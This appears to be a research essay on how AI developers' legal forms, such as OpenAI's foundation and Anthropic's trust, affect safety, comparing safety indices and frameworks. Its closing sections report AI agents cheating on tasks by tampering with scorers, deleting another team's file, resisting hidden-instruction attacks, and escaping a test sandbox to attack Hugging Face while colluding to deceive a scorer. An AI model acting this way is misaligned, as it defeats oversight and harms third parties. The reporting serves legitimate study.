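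Among AI developers, legal structures have sometimes lasted longer than particular promises. Anthropic has kept its trust but weakened its pledge to pause. OpenAI gave up its purely nonprofit form after little more than three years, although a nonprofit still controls the company. For more than two years, Safe Superintelligence has kept to its plan of selling nothing, helped by investors who have not needed revenue from it. None of these companies is old enough to show whether its safety aims can outlast its founders.

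### A new approach or one more competitor

If established organisations are hard to change, a researcher whose employer will not pursue a safer approach may have to start a company to test it. Axios reports that many of the recent founders wanted to work on areas they thought others had neglected, including safety. Anthropic's founders also had to control their own company to put their views on the speed of release into practice.

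The newest companies do differ in their technical approaches. Radical Ventures describes six main ones: models of the physical world, AI that improves itself, learning by trial and error, models that keep learning after release, models that generate text in blocks instead of word by word, and systems that score complete solutions against a set of constraints. Some of these could prove easier to control than today's language models, and it would then be useful to have a company that already knew how to build them. But none of the six is primarily a safety method. AI that improves itself could make control harder, and tests designed for language models may not work on other kinds of system.

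Safety is rarely the stated purpose. Only five of the 90 descriptions in Keenable's list mention safety or interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The descriptions are short and some are missing, so a few more companies may do such work, but most were not founded to do it.

The new companies also have much in common with each other and with the incumbents. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 founders who came from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier developers in its comparison combined. Their shared training could spread both good safety methods and the same blind spots. Nvidia, which makes the chips they need, invests in them more often than any venture capital firm does. Google is a founding investor in Discovery Loop, which Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean started in August 2026, and also supplies the company's cloud computing. Weiss's warning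 about suppliers' informal power therefore applies to many of the newcomers, regardless of their charters.

The case against "responsible" newcomers is that each one adds a competitor. If one joined the nine imaginary developers from earlier with half the risk of each, 0.5 per cent, the total risk of catastrophe would still rise from 8.6 to 9.1 per cent. To offset its own risk, it would have to reduce the risk at each of the others by about an eighteenth. If it instead replaced one of the nine by winning its customers and staff, the total would fall to 8.2 per cent. So a careful newcomer does most good when it displaces a careless developer, and nobody has shown that Anthropic or any later entrant has done so. The calculation leaves out any effect that an extra rival has on how fast the others work.

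A successful newcomer may also attract imitators who don't share its aims. OpenAI and Anthropic were founded partly out of concern for safety, and they have made it easier to finance companies that were not. Radical Ventures calls them the "existence proofs" that investors cite when they back a new lab. The two companies together raised 5.3 billion dollars in the seven years before ChatGPT, and the new labs have since raised roughly seven times as much in a single year. Investors seem to have accepted that a small group of researchers can leave and catch up, which is close to what ecologists mean by legitimation, but they seem much less enthusiastic about mission guardians.

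### When the newcomers might matter

Most of the new companies are still far from the frontier. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a set of forecasts from August 2026 with some updates since mid-October, defines reaching the frontier as having a model ranked among the top five on a recognised index. If a company does not release its models, credible reporting and independent experts would have to establish that it had reached a similar level. The forecast ranges appear to run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

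| Company and founder | Money raised, in dollars | Median forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Ilya Sutskever) | About 8 billion | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI (Misha Laskin) | About 4.6 billion | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines (Mira Murati) | More than 2 billion | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | 1.1 billion | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
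| Discovery Loop (Jeff Dean) | First round not closed | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | About 1 billion | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

The two companies in the table that have released general models were well behind the leading developers. Thinking Machines' first model ranked thirteenth of about a hundred on one index. Reflection's scored 30 on the same index in October 2026, when the fifth-placed model scored 54. A lack of computing power is a large part of the problem. FutureSearch expects Thinking Machines to have the most computing power of the six at the end of 2028, at about 0.9 gigawatts, while OpenAI's Stargate project is heading towards ten.

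FutureSearch expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any of the six has a serious competing model. It helped produce the timelines for *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, so it starts from a view that favours the incumbents. The index also suits companies that build language models, so LeCun's company could achieve its own goals and still barely register on it.

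If the medians are roughly right, these companies will add little variety among the developers of the most capable systems, and little direct risk, for at least four years. They can contribute sooner by developing methods that the larger developers adopt, which gives an advantage to companies that publish their work or release their models. Safe Superintelligence has the earliest median and the clearest safety aim, but FutureSearch expects that outsiders would learn of its progress mainly through leaks and expert assessments. A company with no product has no customers wanting faster releases, but it also gives other developers very little to copy.

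## Which forms survive the need for capital?

Safe Superintelligence can go without products because its investors have been willing to wait. Developers that train the largest models need far more money, and the people who provide it can ask for changes in return. If investors dislike companies that put a mission ahead of profit, those companies are likely to fall behind their rivals or change their form. The histories of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI offer a rough test of this prediction, because each made a legal commitment to the public good at the start and then had to raise billions of dollars.

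### OpenAI

As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shareholders, and its directors owed their duties to its charitable purpose. Typically only fellow directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce such duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter. When OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, it created for-profit subsidiaries that could sell equity, and moved its employees into one of them. The nonprofit's board still oversaw everything. Investors, including Microsoft, agreed to profit caps of up to 100 times their investment.

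That cap could matter only after an enormous success, since an investor who put in $1 billion at the highest multiple could take out $100 billion before reaching it. Weiss doubts that profit caps restrain investors even when they take effect. Large technology companies often invest to get early access to a technology or to gain a customer, and no cap limits what they earn that way.

Caps can also make investors less patient. Suppose a careful approach has a 10 per cent chance of returning 300 times the investment, while a rushed product is certain to return 20 times. Without a cap, the careful approach returns 30 times the investment on average, so investors should prefer it. With a cap of 100 times, it returns 10 times on average, so they should prefer the rushed product. If the rushed product is instead the one with a small chance of a very large return, the cap favours the careful approach.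 A cap could therefore help or harm safety.

On 17 November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. No investor had the legal power to overrule them. But most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for a reversal, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. The board had the right to choose a new chief executive, but it could not make employees stay, and without them OpenAI would have had little left for the board to control.

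People still dispute why the directors acted. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. One former director said the aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission".

In late 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to restructure again. According to Weiss, the plan would have moved control of the AI business from the nonprofit to the for-profit arm and reportedly removed the caps. In April 2025 a group that included three Nobel laureates published a letter, *Not for Private Gain*, urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block it. Both states regulate OpenAI's nonprofit, so both could demand changes.

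The October 2025 settlement gave investors their uncapped shares but left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control and with 26 per cent of the company. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the operating company. The foundation's safety and security committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

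Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that these protections were stronger than those in earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants. But she worries that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The exceptions include the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who attends the company's board without a vote. Under the company's safety framework, however, Altman or a designated alternative decides whether to release a model, so the committee has to step in if it wants a different decision.

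The foundation is legally more secure than the nonprofit's board was in 2023, because its powers now rest on an agreement with a state. But staff can still threaten to leave, and the agreement may not last. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made a stock market listing difficult, OpenAI might well ask the attorneys general to modify it.

### Anthropic

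Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that carries votes for directors but no share of the profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's lawyers, says the trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. The final step was due in May 2027 or eight months after Anthropic had raised a total of $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic seems to have passed that sum by the first half of 2024. Fundraising therefore seems to have brought the trust's majority forward by at least two years, although investment might be expected to weaken a company's commitment to its mission.

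Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Since then, trustees have elected one another to one-year terms. Their main power is to choose directors, which they do not always do promptly. By October 2026 the trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of the four had been vacant since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left the trust with three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie.

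Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, which presumably gives the trust's directors time to object. It is unclear whether the trust can veto anything directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that it can block major decisions, under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If both are right, the trust probably has to act through the directors it appoints.

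The trustees answer to very few people. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company can sue them, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The Harvard Law Review chapter points out that stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but are unlikely to sue trustees who let through a profitable but unsafe product.

Stockholders could also end the trust's power altogether, because what Anthropic calls a failsafe lets a large enough majority of them do so without the trustees' consent. A forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The size of the required majority is hard to establish. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a reference page last checked in March 2026, gives thresholds of 75 and 85 per cent,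 depending on the date and on which stockholders are voting. After Anthropic amended its charter in September, loops found no failsafe in it and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave its founders much more power. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single new share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of every director whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic's leaders had not had extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

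The listing also complicated the trust's majority on the board. Anthropic states in the filing that the trust generally elects and removes most of the directors, but Ortutay reports that it elects only three of the seven outright. It nominates a fourth, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal, and the founders are expected to control the committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. In a serious dispute with the founders, the trust could therefore rely on three votes and would need to win a fourth for a majority.

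The founders may also be able to remove the guardian. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees received their own class of stock, which votes only on limited matters. Public shareholders have at most 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so they could not reach a threshold of 75 or 85 per cent without the founders. If Mowshowitz is right, a power that Anthropic designed for stockholders in general has passed mostly to insiders.

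Lichtenberg explains that the founders' share in this arrangement ends once their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders' share ends. Until then, the trust is a check on the founders that works best when they disagree among themselves or care about its approval.

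None of this settles who can stop a dangerous release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, says the filing does show who can pause a release. Sharma thinks investors should ask whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target, which seems a better question than who holds it.

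Investors were willing to fund a company with a guardian. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about 117 billion dollars from the listing and a private sale alongside it. By Mowshowitz's figures, it already had 131 billion on hand but had committed to spend roughly 800 billion on computing. The two sums together would cover less than a third of that. The rest has to come from revenue or further fundraising, so Anthropic cannot ignore customers and investors for long.

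Some of Anthropic's suppliers also own its stock. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it financing to help pay for its use, bought about $1 billion of the stock. Google bought about $10 billion, which reduced the financing Anthropic could still request from it from $20 billion to $10 billion.

### xAI

xAI had no guardian to remove. No outside body appointed its directors, and none had to agree when it gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024, little more than a year after its founding. The company announced a funding round of 6 billion dollars later that month. The timing fits the idea that capital drives out unusual forms, but it does not show that investors asked for the change. Musk may simply have seen no use for the status.

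The three commitments differ most in how hard they are to undo.

| Power | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust | xAI's benefit status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint directors | All of them | Three of seven, and it nominates a fourth | None |
| Remove directors | All of them | Three; the fourth needs a committee's consent | None |
| Halt a release | Yes, through its safety committee | Probably only through its directors | No |
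| Who can end the arrangement | No investor vote can; OpenAI would need the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement | A supermajority of stockholders, or by one reading the founders with employees | The company and its own shareholders |

On paper, OpenAI now has the strongest guardian of the three, although it has given up more of its original form than Anthropic has. That strength survives largely because OpenAI began as a charity and state officials would not let it give up that status on its own terms. Its founders did not design that strength for a company with investors.

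### Do guardians do too little?

Most legal scholars who doubt these structures expect guardians to give way. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that public companies tend to shed their social commitments, which they call "amoral drift". In their explanation, a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by making it "dirty", for instance by polluting more. Suppose a shareholder would give up 1,000 dollars to prevent the pollution, and the bidder offers 10 dollars more than the shares are worth. If the shareholder has a one in 10,000 chance of casting the deciding vote, refusing is worth only 10 cents. Most shareholders therefore sell, even if nearly all would prefer a clean company. Boards know this, so they adopt the dirty strategy first to keep bidders away.

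Hart and Zingales suggest taking power away from shareholders, through unequal voting rights or boards like those of charitable foundations. OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly that, but the Harvard Law Review chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong people. AI developers depend on scarce researchers and a few suppliers of computing power, and give many of them equity. The chapter calls these people and companies "superstakeholders" because they want profits like any shareholder but can also bring the company to a halt. At OpenAI in 2023, employees and Microsoft reversed the board's decision.

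The argument applies quite well to Anthropic now that it is listed. The founders' majority makes a hostile takeover, the route that worried Hart and Zingales, almost impossible. But if employees can help overrule the trust, one group of superstakeholders now has a formal vote as well as the ability to leave. Much depends on what the employees want. Some join Anthropic because of its mission and would presumably oppose abandoning it, but they also own stock in a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

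Weiss argues that governments should encourage a structure of this kind only if it changes decisions about safety and does not make money and talent so hard to attract that society loses more than it gains. Weiss doubts that the best-known versions meet either condition. Besides the informal power of funders, the main reason is that outsiders with good motives may know too little about a model to recognise a danger that its developers have missed, or to challenge them when they say there is none.

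Even if they hired advisers, Anthropic's trustees would depend heavily on the company's own staff to explain how dangerous a model was. In October 2026 the trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A group like this may, however, be better than AI researchers at noticing when a chief executive is being evasive.

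Weiss's second condition now looks weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI have raised more money than any earlier start-ups, so a guardian does not prevent a leading developer from attracting capital. A guardian could still deter investors from a start-up with less to offer them.

### Do guardians do too much?

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that guardians answer to nobody and their mission is too vague for anyone to reward them for achieving it. Guardians may therefore act rashly and harm both investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Anthropic is one of only three companies they know of where such guardians have been able to override investors whose interests were sharply opposed to the mission. They argue that the other two have already ended in disaster.

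The first is Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream maker. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to an independent board that chose its own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever kept control of finance and operations. The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about two decades. In July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold Unilever securities. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value.

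The Ben & Jerry's board also failed to end the Israeli licensee's sales, which the directors considered incompatible with the company's mission. In 2022 Unilever responded to their attempt by giving the licensee everything it needed to go on selling the ice cream in perpetuity. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses into a separate company.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors risked wiping out the investors, apparently in part because they thought the mission required it. They failed to remove Altman, and nearly all of them lost their seats. The most safety-minded researchers later left, and some started companies that could compete with OpenAI.

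The comparison is useful, but OpenAI fits it less well. The guardians put its investors at risk for a week but did them no lasting harm, since those investors now own part of a much more valuable company. If the independent review was right that the dismissal was not about safety, the dismissal is also a poor example of directors pursuing their mission too far. It is also unclear whether the departures harmed that mission, because researchers who left over safety might have achieved little by staying, and one of the companies they founded does not sell anything.

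The Ben & Jerry's case can also be read another way. Its board had enough power to start a fight but not to win it, because Unilever controlled the operations and could arrange the sales itself. One could conclude that sharing power is the mistake, and that guardians need either more of it or less. Unilever's shares also fell for other reasons, including its failed bid in January 2022 for the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. Fried and Reiter disclose that Fried was an expert witness when one of the disputes they cover went to private arbitration.

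Both companies whose investors could not dismiss the guardians eventually had a crisis, Ben & Jerry's after about 21 years and OpenAI nearly five years after it first took investors. Two crises in 26 company-years suggest a risk of around 8 per cent a year. If the risk was constant and the same at both companies, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 22 per cent. An investor might readily accept a risk at the low end of that range but refuse one at the high end.

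Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's failsafe, which they call a "kill switch", because it limits the damage that guardians can do to investors. They accept the drawback that trustees who know stockholders can dismiss them are more likely to do too little. Whatever the voting threshold, the failsafe protects investors from conscientious guardians as well as reckless ones.

They predict that few companies will deliberately choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. They add that one or two guarded companies will do society little good, since unguarded rivals will take any profitable opportunity that a guardian turns down. This second objection is more serious for anyone who hopes that variety will make AI safer, because it applies even if guardians survive and behave well. The objection is weaker the further ahead the guarded company is. Stopping one release changes very little if several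 rivals have equally capable models, but if the company is six months ahead, stopping its release could give everyone else six months to prepare.

### The case for guardians

Defenders can point first to OpenAI's settlement. Without the nonprofit, no state official would have had grounds to demand that a safety committee be able to halt releases. The 2023 crisis made the board look powerless, but two years later the nonprofit structure still gave state officials enough power to change the terms of a very large corporate restructuring.

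They can also argue that a guardian's formal acts are a poor measure of its influence. Managers who expect the trust's directors to object may delay a model or add safeguards before anybody votes. Such influence would leave little public trace, so the claim is plausible but hard to check. Aprill argues more generally that outsiders can hardly judge how well a company governs itself when it has to publish so little. Anthropic's listing should help a little, because public companies have to disclose more. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that this pressure to be open could matter as much as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure.

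Frazier calls Anthropic's arrangements one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance so far, but also "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the trustees. The founders helped select the first trustees. That could preserve the mission, since the founders know what they meant by it, or it could produce trustees who rarely disagree with the people they are supposed to oversee.

### What investors seem to tolerate

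None of these three companies failed for lack of capital, so they provide no direct evidence of selection in the ecologists' sense. They are also the wrong sample for studying it. If having a guardian halved a start-up's chances of raising enough money, there would be fewer frontier developers with guardians, but those that did raise enough would look as well funded as the rest. A fair test would include start-ups that wanted an unusual form but gave it up after talking to investors, and those that kept it and ran out of money.

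The companies have also changed in different directions. OpenAI moved towards investors in 2019 and again in 2025, and xAI did so in 2024. Anthropic moved the other way when it added the trust, and its listing then shifted power from the trust and outside shareholders to the founders. Even if all three companies had moved in the same direction, chance alone would produce that result one time in four. They also influenced one another, since Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and knew its structure.

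The cases suggest that investors object to some features much more than others. OpenAI's limits on returns are gone, but its guardian kept the right to appoint directors, and Anthropic's trust kept most of the same right through a very large listing. This makes sense because a profit cap reduces investors' returns in every very good outcome, while a guardian costs them nothing until it intervenes, which they may reasonably expect to be rare. Such pressure from investors would leave guardians in place but favour those that seldom intervene.

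It would make the companies more ordinary in other ways. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, which usually keeps founders in control. Anthropic's founders' share follows this pattern, and investors already know how to value it. The trust is unfamiliar to them, and it now has to share power with the founders.

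## Do developers of different forms behave differently on safety?

A guardian that seldom overrules managers could still influence their everyday decisions, such as how thoroughly to test a model or how much to tell outsiders. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the broadest comparison of these practices. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies, with 37 indicators in six areas, and draws on evidence up to 3 June 2026, including survey answers from five of the companies. Each of the seven experts on the panel chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted their letter grades into numbers (4 for an A, 2 for a C, 0 for an F) and averaged them.

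The table compares the results with those that the Future of Life Institute published in December 2025, from evidence up to 8 November.

| Company | Form | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | With a guardian | 2.67 | 2.66 | Both times |
| OpenAI | With a guardian | 2.31 | 2.28 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | Inside a larger company | 2.08 | 2.01 | Both times |
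| Meta | Inside a larger company | 1.10 | 1.32 | Summer only |
| Z.ai | Standalone | 1.12 | 0.88 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | Inside a larger company | 0.98 | 0.87 | Neither time |
| xAI | Inside a larger company since February 2026 | 1.17 | 0.65 | Winter only |
| DeepSeek | Standalone | 1.02 | 0.47 | Neither time |
| Mistral | Standalone | Not graded | 0.33 | Not in summer |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stayed at the top, and their scores barely changed. Of the other five companies in both editions, only Meta improved. Small changes in score mean little, because the summer edition added indicators on harmful incidents and military use, and the panel had lost two members and gained one. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is surely meaningless, and the 0.27 gap between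 OpenAI and Google DeepMind could be too.

### Scores by form

The two companies with mission guardians average 2.47, and the other seven average 0.93. Of those seven, the four inside larger companies average 1.21 and the three standalone companies average 0.56. Two companies picked at random from the nine would be the top two only 1 time in 36.

Country accounts for part of the gap. The five American-owned companies, which include both companies with guardians, average 1.78, and the other four average 0.64. If we compare only the American-owned companies, the lead of those with guardians shrinks from 1.54 points to 1.14. Two companies picked at random from the five would take the top two places 1 time in 10, which few researchers would call strong evidence.

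Google DeepMind has no guardian, but its score is closer to OpenAI's than OpenAI's is to Anthropic's. The largest gap between adjacent companies in the ranking is 0.69 points, between Google DeepMind and Meta, so the scores divide more naturally into three leaders and six others than into companies with and without guardians. All three leaders received a C+ in risk assessment, which covers tests that companies have carried out. In governance and accountability, Google DeepMind received a C−, below OpenAI's C and Anthropic's B.

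### Other explanations for the gap

The 1 in 36 odds would be stronger evidence if somebody had predicted the result before seeing the scores. With nine companies, it is easy to find a pattern afterwards. If a researcher tried ten unrelated ways of singling out two companies, the chance that at least one would pick the top two is 1 − (35/36)¹⁰, or about 25 per cent. The Winter 2025 result adds little evidence, since most of the reviewers had graded the same companies seven months earlier.

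The index also gives some credit for form itself. One of its four indicators for governance and accountability is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, and in the winter edition reviewers said they preferred a public benefit corporation to a pure for-profit. This seems to have little effect on the overall gap. In a recalculation from the published letter grades, which are coarser than the scores, the companies with guardians lead by about 1.6 points across all six areas and by about 1.5 when governance and accountability is excluded.

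A company's rank matches whether it answered the survey even better than whether it has a guardian. The five companies that answered in summer took the top five places, which would happen by chance 1 time in 126. A slightly different five answered in winter, and they also took the top five places. Between the two editions, Meta began to answer and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh.

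Answering the institute's questions counts as an indicator and gives reviewers more evidence to credit. It may well also be a sign that a company takes safety more seriously. The institute admits that it often cannot tell poor safety from poor disclosure, so part of xAI's decline may reflect its silence, although reviewers also criticised it because people had used its chatbot to make sexual images of real people, including children. xAI moved into SpaceX between the two editions, but this may not explain its decline, since DeepSeek's score fell slightly further without any such change of form.

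Even a perfect index could not separate the effects of a company's form from the effects of the people who chose it. Anthropic's founders cared enough about safety to choose an unusual structure and cautious testing, and they might have tested just as carefully in an ordinary company. Google DeepMind's founders also worried early about the risks of AI, and their company ranks third after more than a decade under Google. But early concern is not enough, since xAI's first structure also grew out of worries about safety.

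A company that changes its form but keeps its leaders would be a better test. OpenAI restructured in late October 2025, days before the cutoff for the winter edition's evidence, and by summer its score had hardly changed. This suggests that removing the cap on investors' returns had little immediate effect on safety practices. The restructuring can't show the effect of nonprofit control, because the nonprofit was in control both before and after.

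### What companies promise and disclose

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework would get a full score only if it met the highest standard on every criterion.

| Company | Overall score (%) | Governance only (%) |
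|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 49 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 35 |
| G42 | 24 | 38 |
| Meta | 21 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 12 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 25 |
| Amazon | 18 | 21 |
| xAI | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia | 16 | 23 |
| Magic | 11 | 10 |
| Naver | 10 | 18 |
| Cohere | 8 | 7 |

The two companies with guardians again come first, averaging 33.5 per cent against 16.2 for the other ten. They would still lead without the governance criteria, with OpenAI at about 33 per cent and Anthropic at 29, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, which would tie at 23. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, is a doubtful case because the scorers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write its framework.

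This result supports the safety index less than it appears to. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for frameworks from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel did the grading. Stelling and colleagues also scored only what companies had written, not whether they followed it. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a report on its tests, despite promising in its framework to share such results. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's framework of May 2025, which Anthropic has since replaced with one that contains a weaker pledge to pause.

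The study found that a company combining the best provisions in all twelve frameworks would score 54 per cent, far more than any company scores now. Those provisions come from companies of several forms, which is encouraging for those who value variety. Only Anthropic describes in detail a senior officer responsible for risk, Meta has the best account of how a model could lead to a catastrophe, and only Google DeepMind covers all four main types of risk that the researchers looked for.

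However, the twelve companies share important weaknesses despite having very different owners. None has a proper process for discovering unforeseen kinds of danger, and all score below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept. Similarly, none of the nine companies in the safety index had run a trial of how much its current flagship model could help people cause serious harm. This counts against the hope that a variety of owners will prevent shared blind spots.

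The ranking on transparency is very different. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their training data, their energy use and how people use their models. The average score was 41. IBM, a listed company without a guardian, came first with 95, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs, two smaller companies that sell mainly to other businesses. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were in the middle, averaging 36. Mistral, xAI and the image company Midjourney averaged 15.

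Wan and colleagues found that all four companies that focus on business customers scored well on openness compared with those that serve consumers. That may be because business customers ask more questions before they buy. Wan and colleagues also suspect that the largest AI companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The results are only partly relevant to extreme risks. IBM, for example, can earn a high score by describing where its data came from, and its models are not among the most capable.

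Anthropic and OpenAI tend to disclose the same things as each other, as do Amazon and Google, which fits the idea that form matters. But Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Amazon and Google both run large cloud businesses, so shared history or shared customers could explain the resemblance just as well. Anthropic met all but two of the criteria that OpenAI met, and several others. Anthropic did not prepare its own report for the researchers, whereas OpenAI, Google and Meta did (Stanford CRFM, 2025). Companies that prepared their own reports generally scored higher, so the scores may understate Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

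A developer's openness can also change much faster than its institutional form. Among the six companies in all three editions of the transparency index, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023. Two years later, Meta had fallen to last and OpenAI to fifth. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI throughout, and Meta remained the same kind of company.

### How often models cheat

Frameworks and disclosures are only indirect evidence of how a model behaves. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a more direct test. It measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

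Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that in a test of 20 models across 25 scenarios, the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from those two companies. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 per cent, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds that open models from Nvidia and from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst.

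These results are weaker evidence for guardians than they first appear. They measure conduct rather than reviewers' opinions of a company, but models from the same company differ a great deal. Google's worst model cheated nearly eight times as often as its best, although both had the same owner and framework. An older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, more often than Google's best. The figures are also imprecise, and the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

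The ranking depends on the hazard as well. Gray Swan also tests whether attackers can take over an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document it reads. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to these attacks.

Gray Swan is connected to one of the guardians through its co-founder Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation. The company also sells private tests to AI developers. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Nothing suggests that the connection influenced the results, but a ranking that puts OpenAI first needs support from testers with no such ties.

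The British government's AI Security Institute offers some evidence, though not for OpenAI's lead over Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the institute ran 475 cybersecurity tests on each of several models. Three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4 to 14.1 per cent of them and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent. If the runs were independent, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the best of the three OpenAI models is small enough to be chance, while the gap with the worst probably is not. The institute tested older models on different tasks, so its results do not contradict those that put OpenAI ahead, but the two sets together show that a company's exact position on one test reveals little.

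CyberScoop reports that the institute's researchers found no link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats. They blame developers' training and alignment methods. A developer can change those methods from one model to the next, which may be why cheating rates vary so much within a company whose institutional form has not changed.

### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped from an environment meant to keep them offline. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search of the test's answers. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

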